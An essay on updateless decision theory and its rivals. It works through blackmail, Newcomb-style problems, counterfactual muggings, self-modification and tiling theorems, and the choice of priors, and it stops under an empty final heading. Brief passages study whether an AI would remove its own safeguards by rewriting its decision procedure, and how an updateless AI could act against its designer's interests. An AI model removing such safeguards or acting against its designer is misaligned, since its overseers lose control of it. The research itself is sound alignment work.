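In Schwarz's sharpest version of the blackmail case, the victim can escape ruin by paying $1 once. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely well, though not perfectly, and the victim is certain she will never face a similar situation again. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) refuses to pay because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since she can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He also concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

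The $1 price makes refusing look absurd, but it also makes refusing less likely to be the best policy. Let *a* be the probability that the blackmailer threatens her if she would pay, *b* the probability that he threatens her if she would refuse, and R the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for her as ruin. On average, a policy of paying costs *a* × $1 and a policy of refusing costs the equivalent of *b* × R. If R is $1 million, refusing is better only if *b* is less than a millionth of *a*. UDT would therefore have her pay $1 to a blackmailer who is merely a good judge of character. If he demanded $100,000, refusing would be better as long as *b* was less than a tenth of *a*.

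Schwarz suggests that people can get the benefits of refusing blackmail by having different preferences, without changing their decision theory. An agent so proud that she would rather be ruined than give in will refuse even under CDT, because refusing gives her what she wants most. Blackmailers who know this have no reason to threaten her. Pride has the same effect here as concern for the other player has in the prisoner's dilemma, and Schwarz thinks that evolution may therefore have favoured pride and sympathy instead of a different way of choosing.

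The suggestion explains why refusing can feel right, but pride and UDT don't always lead to the same choice. If the blackmailer picked his victims at random, a proud agent would still accept ruin rather than pay. An agent following UDT would pay, because her policy would not affect whether he threatened her.

### How to compare the theories' followers

Defenders often reply that a decision theory should be judged by how well its followers do. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether parents should have to hide decision theory textbooks from their children, in case the children adopt the "correct" theory and do worse as a result.

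Schwarz answers that the result depends on whom one compares. Among people who have already received the blackmailer's threat, those who pay do better. Among people who see $1 million in a transparent box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more, as they do among people who see an empty box. Followers of FDT come out ahead only if the comparison includes how often people get into each situation.

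A commenter objected that some of these comparisons involve people who could not exist, because a blackmailer who is never wrong never threatens anyone who would refuse. Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind. He thought a better test was to compare results across a wide range of decision problems, however the problems came about, and judged that selfish followers of CDT generally do better on it. He admitted that he could not prove his test was the right one.

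Schwarz's example of a man deciding whether to have a child raises the same question. The man knows a child would make him miserable, but he would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. He also has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so under FDT he has a child. Schwarz points out that followers of FDT have much worse lives here than followers of CDT. That comparison covers only people who exist. A defender of FDT might also want to count the people who were never born because their fathers followed CDT, but it is hard to say how bad it is never to be born.

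One can also rig the comparison. MacAskill notes that if someone burned followers of FDT at the stake, parents would want their children to follow any other theory. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in the problem itself. MacAskill objects that they haven't defined this class properly. Schwarz asks what "depends" means. If it means that behaviour is evidence of the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. And a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on a box's contents, which the agent can't control.

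Demski offers a more precise setting, in which one player moves through a tree of choices and chance events. He says that nobody can describe an unfair problem in this form. UDT amounts to choosing the best strategy for the whole tree, while CDT requires the strategy to also be best from each later point onwards, taken by itself. The claim that UDT does best is clear and true in this setting, but success here means the value of the whole strategy. A critic who evaluates choices from the point the agent has reached can accept the result and still reject UDT.

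Sometimes the policy that is best beforehand also looks sensible later. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) discusses a betting case by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

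Under EDT she always bets on the Red Sox. If she is going to win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she is going to lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. She can expect to lose $7 over the series. Under CDT she ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees each time and can expect to gain $7. Under UDT she does the same, because always backing the Yankees is the better policy by her prior. (Switching teams according to what she hears isn't possible, since the predictor would sometimes have nothing true to tell her.)

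### Binding oneself and keeping to plans

A defender of standard decision theory could say that agents who do badly in such cases lack an ability rather than a better theory. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne take this view of a story in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first piece is half the apple, the second is a quarter, and so on. He offers Eve all the pieces within two minutes. The value of each piece to her equals its size. If she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10 on the same scale.

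Taking the piece in front of her makes Eve better off whatever she does about the other pieces, so she takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after the hundredth piece, she would get almost 1. Arntzenius and his co-authors think her trouble comes from being unable to bind herself and does not count against the theory she follows.

Meacham rejects this defence. An agent who can bind herself has additional options, so she faces a different problem, and good advice for that problem does not excuse bad advice for this one. The defence would be reasonable if no theory could do better without binding, but Meacham gives an example of one that can. Under what he calls cohesive decision theory, the agent does what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. The value of a complete strategy s is

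CoEU(s) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : s) · iu(wᵢ)

where iu is her initial utility function and ic(wᵢ : s) is the probability, by her initial beliefs, of possible world wᵢ if she follows s. She finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it gives for her present situation.

This is very close to UDT, but the formula doesn't refer to algorithms, and Meacham allows both a causal and an evidential reading of it. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes the forecast before the agent is born, the agent takes both boxes on the causal reading, as she would under CDT but not necessarily under UDT.

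Meacham also answers people who ask why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial beliefs rather than her current ones. If by "reasonable" they mean what standard decision theory recommends, they are assuming that the standard theory is correct. If they mean what cohesive decision theory recommends, then the agent is already doing what is reasonable given her current beliefs. He thinks the way to justify the theory is to show that it gives intuitively correct advice. This is a good answer, but it makes Bomb a problem for the theory, because the evidential version gives advice in that case that many people find unacceptable.

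In the philosopher Edward McClennen's older theory of resolute choice, an agent carries out a plan because she adopted it, even if she would otherwise prefer to do something else when the time comes. Meacham notes that this theory requires an earlier commitment, while his own cohesive decision theory requires no earlier plan, foresight or willpower. UDT doesn't require them either. A resolute traveller who planned to pay the driver in Parfit's desert will do so, but if Omega surprises her with a request for $100, she has no earlier plan to carry out.

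Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. According to some, it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. These don't help the case for UDT if the agent never made a plan, and even if it did, seeing a bomb is an excellent reason to reconsider. Other arguments, which are closer to the case for UDT, start from which ways of deliberating are beneficial and conclude that it is rational to act on a beneficial one even against one's preferences.

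MacAskill answers arguments of this second kind by distinguishing a good method from a correct standard. In chess, "don't bring out your queen too early" is useful advice, but a player who could give checkmate at once by moving her queen early should ignore it, because checkmate wins the game. He therefore recommends applying CDT separately to acts, character traits, rules and anything else one might evaluate. It can then be right to be the sort of person who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas and still wrong to cooperate in a particular one.

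Demski replies that an algorithm's output on a given input is one of the things to evaluate. In Bomb, changing that output also changes what the simulation does, so "Left" is the best output even by causal standards. MacAskill's view would then approve of both the output "Left" and the act of taking Right, although an agent whose algorithm returns "Left" can't take Right.

Bermúdez (2010) argues that the perspective from which resolute choice seems compelling is not the one from which it can guide action. This problem also applies to UDT. In Bomb, the table of policies describes the agent's prospects before the prediction, but she has to choose after it. UDT does tell her what to do, because she can work out the best policy at any time, but she may still ask why she should act on a calculation that ignores how things have turned out.

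### Four reasons to become updateless

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) distinguishes four reasons that might persuade someone who starts with ordinary views about decisions and does not care especially about herself to act as UDT recommends. These reasons respond to the objection in different ways.

| Reason | Premise it challenges | Does it apply if she has made no commitment? | Can a causal decision theorist accept it? |
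|---|---|---|---|
| She would benefit from a general commitment | The third, if any | No | Yes, for later predictions |
| She cares about other possible worlds | The second | Yes | No |
| She may be in a simulation | The first | Yes | Yes |
| The rival theories fail | The third | Yes | Only by giving up CDT |

An agent who can't foresee every problem she will face might resolve, once and for all, to do whatever she would have committed herself to at the time of the resolution, had she thought of it. The post calls the result "Son of CDT" or "Son of EDT", depending on the theory she started with. The resolution gives her no reason to pay if Omega asks for the $100 before she makes it. If Omega made its prediction before the resolution but asks afterwards, she refuses under Son of CDT, because the resolution cannot have caused the prediction. Under Son of EDT she may pay, because the resolution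 was evidence of what Omega had predicted.

An agent who cares about other possible worlds can have reason to pay even if she never resolved to do so. If she thinks there is a world where the coin landed the other way, and cares what happens there, paying may be the better act by her own values. She must also regard her choice as linked to events in that world, which a causal decision theorist would not do. If Omega had bet on a digit of pi instead of a coin, she would have to care about an impossible world in which that digit is different.

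The chance of being in a simulation could give even a causal decision theorist who has made no commitment a reason to follow the policy. But if she is in a simulation, Omega's account of her situation is false, which is awkward because Omega is supposed to be honest. Simulating a complex agent exactly also takes a lot of computation, and a rougher simulation might behave differently. Omega could also change the simulation's goals. If she wants paperclips, it might simulate someone who reasons as she does but wants staplers, and so has no reason to help her get paperclips. Finally, she needs probabilities for where she is, and combining them with the wrong decision theory can expose her to Dutch books.

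This last difficulty is the post's main reason for taking seriously the rejection of every rival to UDT. But the failure of other theories would not show that the third premise is false. An agent who has seen the coin can still say that she wins by keeping her money.

These reasons also differ in how they apply to Bomb. The predictor is long dead, so a causal decision theorist's resolution to take Left probably came too late to affect the prediction. As Dai observed, the possibility that she is a simulation gives a selfish agent no reason to take Left. An agent who cares about other possible worlds, weighted by her prior, does have a reason, because she would accept burning to death so that her counterparts could each save $100. Whether a person should care about her counterparts that much is at least as hard to settle as the original question.

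### UDT as a theory of commitment

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied (2026) proposes to stop treating theories like UDT as accounts of rational action. Everyone agrees that committing in advance can be useful, so Schmied suggests a single general commitment, made as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. UDT researchers would then study what this commitment covers, and decision theorists could still call some of the resulting acts irrational. An agent who takes Left in Bomb would do so out of loyalty to her past self, without claiming that it is the rational choice.

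This makes the behaviour easier to understand, since people do keep promises to themselves when they no longer feel like it. It also fits MacAskill's complaint that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT, which evaluate acts directly.

The proposal's weak point is its notion of commitment. Meacham distinguishes two ways an agent might bind herself. She might have an option that fixes her later acts, leaving her no choice when the time comes. Nobody can then call her later act irrational, but few people have such an option. Or she might simply have the willpower to carry out a plan. Then she can still take Right when she sees the bomb, and she can ask why she shouldn't. McClennen's answer is that she committed herself, but that is a claim about what she has reason to do, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

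The proposal also covers less than UDT if the commitment has to be an actual event. Someone who first hears of such commitments when Omega asks for $100 has made none, and making one then can't affect Omega's earlier prediction. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for people, because nobody has been predicting them accurately enough before they commit. That may well be true, but it leaves out the cases in which UDT differs from a causal decision theorist's resolution.

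Schmied regards commitment theory as a starting point. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which summarizes the series of posts that includes the proposal, says that the full view makes no sense without metaphysical commitments and promises to argue that these are true. Dai objected to giving up the word "rational" even temporarily. He thought working out what rationality is mattered more than making particular recommendations easier to accept. He also did not want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational when a theory on which they should always be rational had not yet been ruled out.

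## Whether an updateless agent would keep its decision theory

Defenders of UDT think it may be the theory Dai is waiting for, because an agent who follows it seems to have no reason to force her future self to do anything. Their argument concerns an agent who can rewrite her own decision procedure. Such an agent is reflectively consistent if she would leave the procedure unchanged.

Newcomb's problem showed that a causal decision theorist would not keep her decision theory. In the discussion of *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky imagined such an agent who can rewrite her code at 7 a.m. She would program herself to take one box if the predictor examines her code after 7, but both boxes if it examined her code at 6:59.

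Any agent who conditions on her observations can face a similar choice. If she expects to refuse in the counterfactual mugging once she has seen the coin, she should be willing beforehand to spend up to $4,950, the value of a policy of paying, to bind herself to that policy. An updateless agent would spend nothing on this, because when Omega asks, she will compare the same policies using the same prior and utilities, and will pay anyway.

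This argument makes several assumptions:

- The agent keeps the same prior and the same utility function. Selfish values that change when someone copies her would break this condition.
- Her later choices fit together, so she doesn't end up with a policy that no single change can improve but that is worse than another.
- The results depend on what she does and not on how she came to do it.
- A choice has the same links to other events whether she makes it now or later.
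- She can trust her later self's calculations without doing them all in advance.

### What Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, turned the argument into theorems. They say that an agent trusts another if, given a specified set of possible changes to the other's behaviour, she would choose to make none of them. An agent's properties "tile" if she trusts her later selves to keep them, so that the properties repeat through time as tiles repeat across a floor. In practice, they are concerned that a safeguard in an AI system may not last if the system has a reason to remove it.

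In their model, a policy is a table with one act for each observation, and memories count as part of the observation. Some acts are self-modifying, meaning they overwrite other entries in the table. Each of these has a twin that looks the same to everyone else but leaves the table unchanged. For example, a robot might take a soldering iron to its own circuits, or only pretend to. The agent's effective policy is the table that results from replacing every self-modifying act with its twin and writing in the entries the original acts would have forced.

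The first theorem, about UDT1.1, assumes that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. For any policy that includes self-modification, its effective policy leads to the same behaviour without self-modification, so the two policies have the same expected utility. An agent who follows UDT1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify herself.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because UDT1.1 chooses every act in one calculation, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. A real agent has to do new thinking when she reaches a situation. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that she must trust her future self to pursue her goals intelligently without being able to predict exactly what it will do. An agent who reasons only by formal proof also can't simply trust her later proofs, because Löb's theorem implies that a consistent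 formal system cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that this problem doesn't apply to reasoning with probabilities, which is why the new results use expected utility.

UDT1 chooses one act at a time and so leaves room for trust, but it can coordinate badly. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which she pressed, learns that she is on her second try, and presses again. She gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If she thinks she presses red on the other try with probability q, pressing green has an expected value of $10(1 − q) and pressing red $5q, so she presses red when q is above 2/3. In that case, on the first try, she would press green and rewrite herself to press green again.

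The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its acts also seems at least as good to her by itself. Under this condition and the earlier one, an agent who follows UDT1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. But Demski and colleagues concede that this agent trusts herself only because they assumed she thinks her own decisions are good.

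In the third theorem, the agent reasons about how her later self decides. The table shows the steps of the proof, from the value of modifying herself to the value of leaving herself alone.

| What she evaluates | Compared with the line above |
|---|---|
| Modifying herself now to force a later act | |
| Performing the harmless twin now and the forced act later | Equal, because only her behaviour matters |
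| The best pair of acts, one now and one later | At least as good, by definition |
| The best act now, if her later self picks its part of the best pair | At least as good, because she expects that choice to be worth as much as the best pair |
| The best act now, if her later self picks what looks best by itself | Equal, because she is certain that the two choices coincide |
| The best act now | Equal, because she is certain that her later self follows UDT1 |

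She doesn't need to know which act her later self will choose, but each modification may change only one later act and may not force another modification.

The theorems rule out a strict preference for modification, but she could still be indifferent. Demski and colleagues call their results "mathematical sketches". The fourth line of the table requires her to know how good her later choice will be without knowing what it is, which they compare to knowing the value of one's next chess move before finding the move. The proof also requires her to form expectations about her own expectations, which is difficult to do consistently. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that a similar result holds for agents with limited computing power.

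Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. According to *Understanding Trust project update*, the follow-up paper *Communication & Trust* gives every act some chance, by the agent's own estimate, of disrupting her computation, rather than treating self-modification as a separate class of acts that always work. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses the chess problem. If the agent underestimates the value of her later choice by at most ε, modifying herself can seem better than her best ordinary act by at most ε. Demski has since given decision theory a lower priority and now studies trust between agents who do update, according to MATS's *Abram Demski*.

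### When the same choice has different correlations

The fourth assumption, that a choice has the same links whenever the agent makes it, may be false. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes a case in which Alice and Bob each send a successor to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each successor can pay $1 to give the other side $10. Alice and Bob can each send either a program that always defects or one that follows an updateless version of EDT. Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to send either. Nobody observes or predicts anyone else's choice.

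The two updateless programs would almost certainly act alike, so Alice's would calculate that paying is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = $4 and defecting is worth $0, and it would pay. But Alice believes that her choice of program is no evidence about what Bob or his program will do.

| Alice sends | Expected from Bob's side | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The updateless program | $5 | $1 | $4 |
| The defector | $5 | $0 | $5 |

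She sends the defector. If she had been sure that Bob would choose as she did, sending programs that pay would have been worth $9 to her, and sending defectors would have been worth nothing. Finnveden concludes that an agent who follows EDT wants her successor to cooperate with those whose choices were correlated with hers when she chose it, but not to act on new correlations of its own. If the programs could see each other, sending the updateless one would be much better.

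Alice follows ordinary EDT here, but the argument seems to extend to an updateless agent who evaluates one act at a time. Alice has observed nothing, so judging by her prior doesn't change the figures. Her present and later choices are still different events, and her prior can link them to different facts, so she may prefer to make the later choice now.

The example conflicts with the theorems' fairness condition. If Alice sends the updateless program and it defects, the result is worth about $0 to her, because its defection is evidence that Bob's program defects too. Sending the defector is worth $5. Alice's program defects in both cases, so the condition requires the two cases to have equal value.

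Demski replied that every tiling result needs assumptions, so the question is when a decision theory tiles, not whether it does. The environment must respond only to the policy an agent carries out, not to how she computed it. Demski regards choosing an act now and binding oneself to it earlier as two ways of computing the same policy, so penalizing an agent for the method she used would be as unfair as penalizing a program for the language it is written in.

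The reply correctly identifies the condition the theorems need, but "fair" is a misleading word for it. Bob's program can't detect how Alice decides, so nobody in the example rewards or punishes her for it. The difference is in what her choice is evidence of, so the condition restricts her beliefs as well as her environment. The condition also seems unlikely to hold over long periods. A person who programs an AI today probably reasons much like other people, while the AI's decision a thousand years later may be correlated mainly with the decisions of other advanced AIs.

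Demski accepted that the assumption is a large one and thought UDT might need generalizing. If UDT fails to tile without the assumption but an agent using it still chooses a sensible successor, he would count that as a success. By that standard, Alice may have done nothing wrong, even though she declined to pass on her decision theory.

### Being a program and choosing one

A programmer also decides before her program does, and the two may disagree about what the program should do. *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* describes a finite set of N numbered programs. Omega draws one at random and runs it with its own number given twice as input. If the program answers "one box", Omega puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. The other box holds $1,000 as usual. The player's program, also from the set, then receives its own number and the number of Omega's program, and chooses one box or both.

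Suppose the player's program sees two equal numbers. Omega has run the same code on the same input, so it seems the program should take one box. Now consider a programmer choosing between two programs. Program A takes one box if the numbers are equal and both boxes otherwise. Program B always takes both.

| Omega draws | Program A wins | Program B wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
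| B | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Any other program | The same as B | The same as A |

The programmer should write B, which is worth $1,000/N more on average. Writing A would not make Omega any more likely to draw a program that takes one box.

Three common arguments for one-boxing in the original problem now lead to different choices. An agent who does whatever it would have been best to commit to takes both boxes. An agent who thinks of herself as controlling every copy of her computation takes one box. An agent who reasons that she may be Omega's forecast also takes one box, because Omega's program always receives equal numbers and the player's program rarely does.

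One reader compared the situation to having an evil twin. For every program that takes one box when the numbers match, another does the opposite, and Omega is equally likely to draw either. If the set contains only these two, writing the one-boxer is worth $500,500 and writing its twin is worth $501,000. On this view, the conflict comes from updating, because someone who conditions on the numbers being equal ignores the case in which Omega draws the twin.

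Another reader pointed out that a program following UDT1.1 chooses a whole mapping, so it should agree with the programmer. Whether it does depends on what it holds fixed when it imagines a different answer. If a different mapping means being a different member of the set, taking both boxes is better by $1,000/N. If the program keeps its own number and imagines that this same code gives a different answer, taking one box is better by $999,000/N, even without conditioning on the draw. A programmer can only make the first comparison, since she chooses among programs whose answers are already fixed. Dai's formula leaves the choice between the two comparisons to M, his unspecified mathematical intuition.

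Some readers found the problem uninteresting because N is so large that the expected gain is a tiny fraction of a cent. But with two programs, the expected gain is $500.

### Two people who each design an AI

Dai raised a similar worry in a 2009 comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In his example, Omega asks two people to design one AI each. The AIs will face problems such as Newcomb's and the counterfactual mugging, then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against each other without seeing each other's code. Each designer receives her AI's total score. Dai thought that people should defect in such a dilemma because their decisions are not logically linked. He thought the designers should therefore build AIs that defect too, even if this means adding an exception to an updateless algorithm.

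He disliked exceptions and considered a rule without any, under which the AI would do whatever its creator would have wanted. If the creator followed CDT, he conjectured, the AI would take one box in Newcomb's problem, defect in the prisoner's dilemma and be reflectively consistent. It would also refuse to pay Omega if Omega had made its prediction before the creator began programming the AI. An agent can therefore be content with its decision theory without choosing as UDT recommends, so reflective consistency alone can't show that UDT is correct.

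Yudkowsky denied that the designers' decisions are independent. Dai expected every clever designer to see that defecting was the smart choice, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that their reasoning was correlated. With Finnveden's amounts, a designer who follows EDT should build an AI that pays if doing so raises by more than ten percentage points the probability that the other designer does the same.

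Dai answered that some designers would not share Yudkowsky's intuition and would build AIs that defect. These AIs would do best if nobody could tell them from the others. He also argued that an agent who always defects in such games gains nothing by becoming cooperative unless others can find out that it has changed. Yudkowsky agreed that a pure causal decision theorist would cooperate only with those who saw its code after the change, but he didn't think people were pure causal decision theorists. Neither had evidence about how strongly designers' choices are correlated, which is partly an empirical question.

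A designer who accepts UDT might still not want to build an updateless AI. *Pitfalls of building UDT agents* argues that the AI would probably not be aligned with her unless their priors were nearly identical, and doubts that there is an objective prior for both to share. In the counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying $100 for a possible $10,000 is worthwhile if the prior probability that the coin lands on the rewarding side is above about 1%. Suppose the AI's prior gives that side 50% and the designer's gives it 0.5%. After they see the coin land the other way, they agree about every fact, but the AI pays $100 of her money, which she would have kept. If both updated on what they saw, both would refuse to pay. The post therefore favours AIs that keep updating at least until they know what their designers know.

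## Which prior to use, and whether the agent can learn

An AI that gives Omega its designer's money may agree with her about every fact and differ only in its prior. When agents condition on evidence, such differences usually matter less as the evidence accumulates. Suppose one person thinks a hypothesis is as likely as its rival, and another thinks it is a hundred times less likely. Both then see evidence that is a million times more probable if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The first person's odds in its favour become a million to one and the second's become ten thousand to one, so they will act alike in most decisions.

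Under UDT, an observation selects the part of the policy that the agent carries out, but it leaves the weights of the possible worlds unchanged. Let w be the prior weight of her situation and v the prior weight of a world that her observations have ruled out. Suppose an act would gain her g in her own situation and lose her h in the other world, where someone predicts it and dislikes it. She should perform the act only if

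w · g > v · h

Her evidence that she isn't in the other world doesn't change v, however strong it is. v matters unless nobody in that world responds to her act, in which case h is zero.

Further observations can make things worse. The weight w is the prior probability of everything she has seen, so watching ten tosses of a fair coin reduces the weight of her situation to 1/1,024 of what it was. An agent who conditions would scale this weight back up, but a UDT agent doesn't. Meanwhile, a being elsewhere who cares about her response to that exact sequence of tosses keeps its full weight.

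Demski mostly argues for updateless reasoning in *coherent care*, but calls the need for a prior "a real cost of UDT". An adviser who follows EDT needs to know only the agent's present beliefs, preferences and options, and one who follows CDT also needs some causal information. An adviser who follows UDT must also know what prior she should use, including which mathematical truths it should contain.

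### Paying forever

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a variant of the counterfactual mugging in which Omega returns every week, forever, to ask the agent for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid her $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that she would pay.

Under UDT she always pays. Judged from before the toss, each week's payment is worth $4,950, the same as in a single mugging, and the policy's value is the sum of these amounts, with later weeks discounted to keep it finite. By week 100 she has handed over $10,000 because of a toss whose result she has known for almost two years. Demski suspects that many people who would pay the first time would feel like fools by then.

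Dai thought UDT's behaviour was fine here. Another reader compared the case to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Over fifty years, she would risk about $260,000 for an even chance of $26 million. Someone who accepts the original mugging has little reason to refuse this one. Demski conceded that the example mostly appeals to people who already share the worry.

The case is harder if Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin. The digit could not have been different, so the agent is paying for the sake of an impossible world. If her prior gives the digit an even chance of being 0 or 1, the calculation is the same as before and she pays forever, but if it already includes the digit's value, she has no reason to pay even once. Whether UDT tells her to pay therefore depends on how much mathematics the prior should include, which someone has to decide first.

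One reader would always pay on the coin but was inclined never to pay on the digit, because a different digit would be inconsistent with other things we know. Another suggested that if the agent would have calculated the digit by day 1,000 anyway, she might stop paying on day 1,001, since she would have refused a first offer made that day. Demski was unsure, because in the imagined world the agent's calculation would presumably have given the other answer.

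### Lizard worlds

People who say that an agent using UDT pays Omega usually assume that her prior matches the odds in the story. Demski asks how she came to have such a prior. More realistically, she has lived for some time and gathered good evidence that she faces this problem. To conclude that she pays, we must then also assume that nothing else in her prior affects how she should respond.

Demski's counterexample is a world of lizards who value updating for its own sake. They richly reward anyone whose policy is to act as an agent who conditions would act, apart from the effect of their own reward. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability q to waking among the lizards, who would pay her R, and otherwise she wakes on Earth and plays Omega's game. Refusing Omega is the better policy if

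q · R > (1 − q) · $4,950

Any reward above $4,950 is enough if q = 1/2, but the reward has to be about $5 billion if q is one in a million. She then refuses Omega even on Earth, where she can see that there are no lizards, because of the reward the lizards would have paid her.

She can't easily leave such worlds out of her prior, because she needs a broad one to learn about surprising environments. The Solomonoff prior, for example, gives some weight to every hypothesis a computer program can express, and more to those that shorter programs can express. Demski expects an updateless agent with such a prior to obey "random imperatives from imaginary Lizards".

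A reader objected that the prior may put just as much weight on worlds that punish updating, in which case the two would cancel out. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel, and still expected imaginary worlds to influence the agent more than her knowledge of her own world does in many situations. Neither worked this out for a particular prior.

Dai asked why this was a special problem for UDT. An agent who conditions might assign a high prior probability to a God who never intervenes on Earth but will reward her after death for not eating apples. She would avoid apples all her life. Dai asked why, if the solution is a reasonable prior that gives little weight to such Gods, it wouldn't also solve the problem of the lizards.

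Demski answered that UDT has both problems, and that the remedies for Dai's do not work on the lizards.

| Remedy | How it helps an agent who conditions | Why it doesn't help under UDT |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Hypotheses that predict badly lose probability | Only the prior probability matters |
| A preference for simple hypotheses | Strange Gods take longer to describe | Lizards who reward a general habit in many worlds don't need a description of Earth |
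| Feedback on the agent's estimates of value | A trainer can correct her expectations | The feedback doesn't change the prior weight of the lizards |

The first row is the most important. Evidence can't help with Dai's God either, because a world with a God who never intervenes looks the same as a world without one. So everyone has to rely on a sensible prior to some extent, but only the updateless agent has to worry about worlds she can see she isn't in.

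The second row is less certain. Demski noted that if the utility anyone can receive is limited, lizards who reward behaviour in many worlds have less to offer for behaviour on Earth. The lizards could avoid this problem by rewarding only agents who refuse such muggings everywhere.

### Updating late

One remedy is for the agent to update after a delay. Let Pₜ be the beliefs she would have at time t if she had conditioned on everything so far. Under what Demski calls Eventual Learning, she follows UDT at time t with the earlier beliefs P_f(t) as her prior. The function f(t) may lag far behind t, but it must grow without limit, so she eventually takes every fact she learns into account.

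Suppose she always uses her beliefs from 52 weeks earlier, and has long known how Omega operates. If Omega keeps asking her to pay over the same coin toss, she pays for a year and then stops. If it tosses a new coin every week, she always pays, because her year-old beliefs never include the latest result. She also stops trying to please the lizards after a year on Earth.

The delay conflicts with her earlier preferences. Before the toss she would have preferred to pay every week, so she would have bound herself to do that if she could. Demski replied in 2024 that no theorem showed UDT to be free of such conflicts, but Demski and colleagues sketched results of this kind in March 2025. However, an agent with a foolish prior can satisfy the conditions of those theorems as well as one with a sensible prior, and she would then be content to go on pleasing the lizards.

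A second remedy keeps UDT and restricts the prior. Demski's condition, Learning-UDT, requires that for every n there is a time after which all the agent's choices are also best according to Pₙ. Worlds the agent has ruled out may then influence her for a while but not forever. The objection is that nothing in reality prevents Omega from returning every week forever, so a prior that excludes this is a delusion. Demski grants the point for the sake of argument and compares the restriction to a common assumption in learning theory, that the environment contains no traps from which a learner can't recover. It is an open question whether a prior can meet the condition and still be broad enough for the agent to learn what kinds of problems she faces.

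A commenter on Demski's post would have the agent keep its prior about physics but learn about logic. This might explain why the mugging based on π seems worse than the one based on a coin. The commenter believed that a formal version would imply something like Eventual Learning, but had not yet proved it.

### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent may also discover a possibility that her prior left out, as when someone learns of a crucial rule halfway through a board game. She can't condition on it, because she never gave it a probability. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose that she ask what prior she should have had at the start if she had known of the possibility. From then on, she follows the policy that is best by that prior among those that fit what she has already done.

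Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice plays against a predictor, which works out how she will respond and then moves first. Suppose she gets 1 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. An ordinary predictor will swerve if it expects her to dare whatever it does, so she plans to dare regardless and expects to get 1.

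When the predictor dares, it occurs to Alice for the first time that some predictors may be reckless and dare regardless of what she would do. Let c be the probability she should have given at the start to this predictor being reckless. Never swerving was then worth (1 − c) − 10c = 1 − 11c, and a policy of swerving when the predictor dares was worth −1, so she should swerve if c is above 2/11, or about 18%. She swerves if she thinks c is 50%, but if she thinks it is 5%, she keeps to her plan and crashes, since an ordinary predictor would already have swerved. An agent who conditioned on seeing the predictor dare would swerve in either case.

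An ordinary predictor can exploit this by daring on purpose, so that Alice thinks of the reckless type and swerves, getting −1 instead of 1. Macé and his co-authors show that in some games no policy is both best by the revised prior and safe from such exploitation, and they prefer the one that is best by the revised prior. When a critic compared Alice to someone who gives in to threats, Macé and his co-authors replied that she would also have chosen to swerve if she had known about reckless predictors from the beginning.

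Macé and his co-authors leave open how an agent should set the revised prior. One popular rule keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old hypotheses, but philosophers have objected that a new possibility may be evidence for one old hypothesis over another. Macé and his co-authors would also like agents to revise their priors when they discover better principles for setting them, though their formal account covers only new possibilities.

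Demski uses the word "open-minded" more broadly. Suppose programmers know exactly what humans value and are building an updateless AI, but must still choose its prior. With a very broad prior, the AI would make sacrifices for worlds that nobody believes in. The programmers would rather use the human prior, but they have only narrowed it down to two candidates, and the AI will later be able to tell which is right. If acting on an even mixture of the two would be disastrous according to the correct prior, the programmers should want the AI to update on which one is correct. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still finding out which prior they endorse.

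The difference matters for the lizards. An agent who has already thought of them discovers no new possibility when she looks around and sees none, so the formal rule of Macé and his co-authors doesn't change the weight she gives them. Demski wants her to be able to reduce that weight as she learns which prior is correct. A critic saw no reason to think this kind of updating is safe, since Omega could just as well bet on which prior she will come to endorse. Demski was willing to assume that Omega won't make such bets, as long as the resulting theory still behaves fairly sanely if Omega does.

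### Puppies and rainbows

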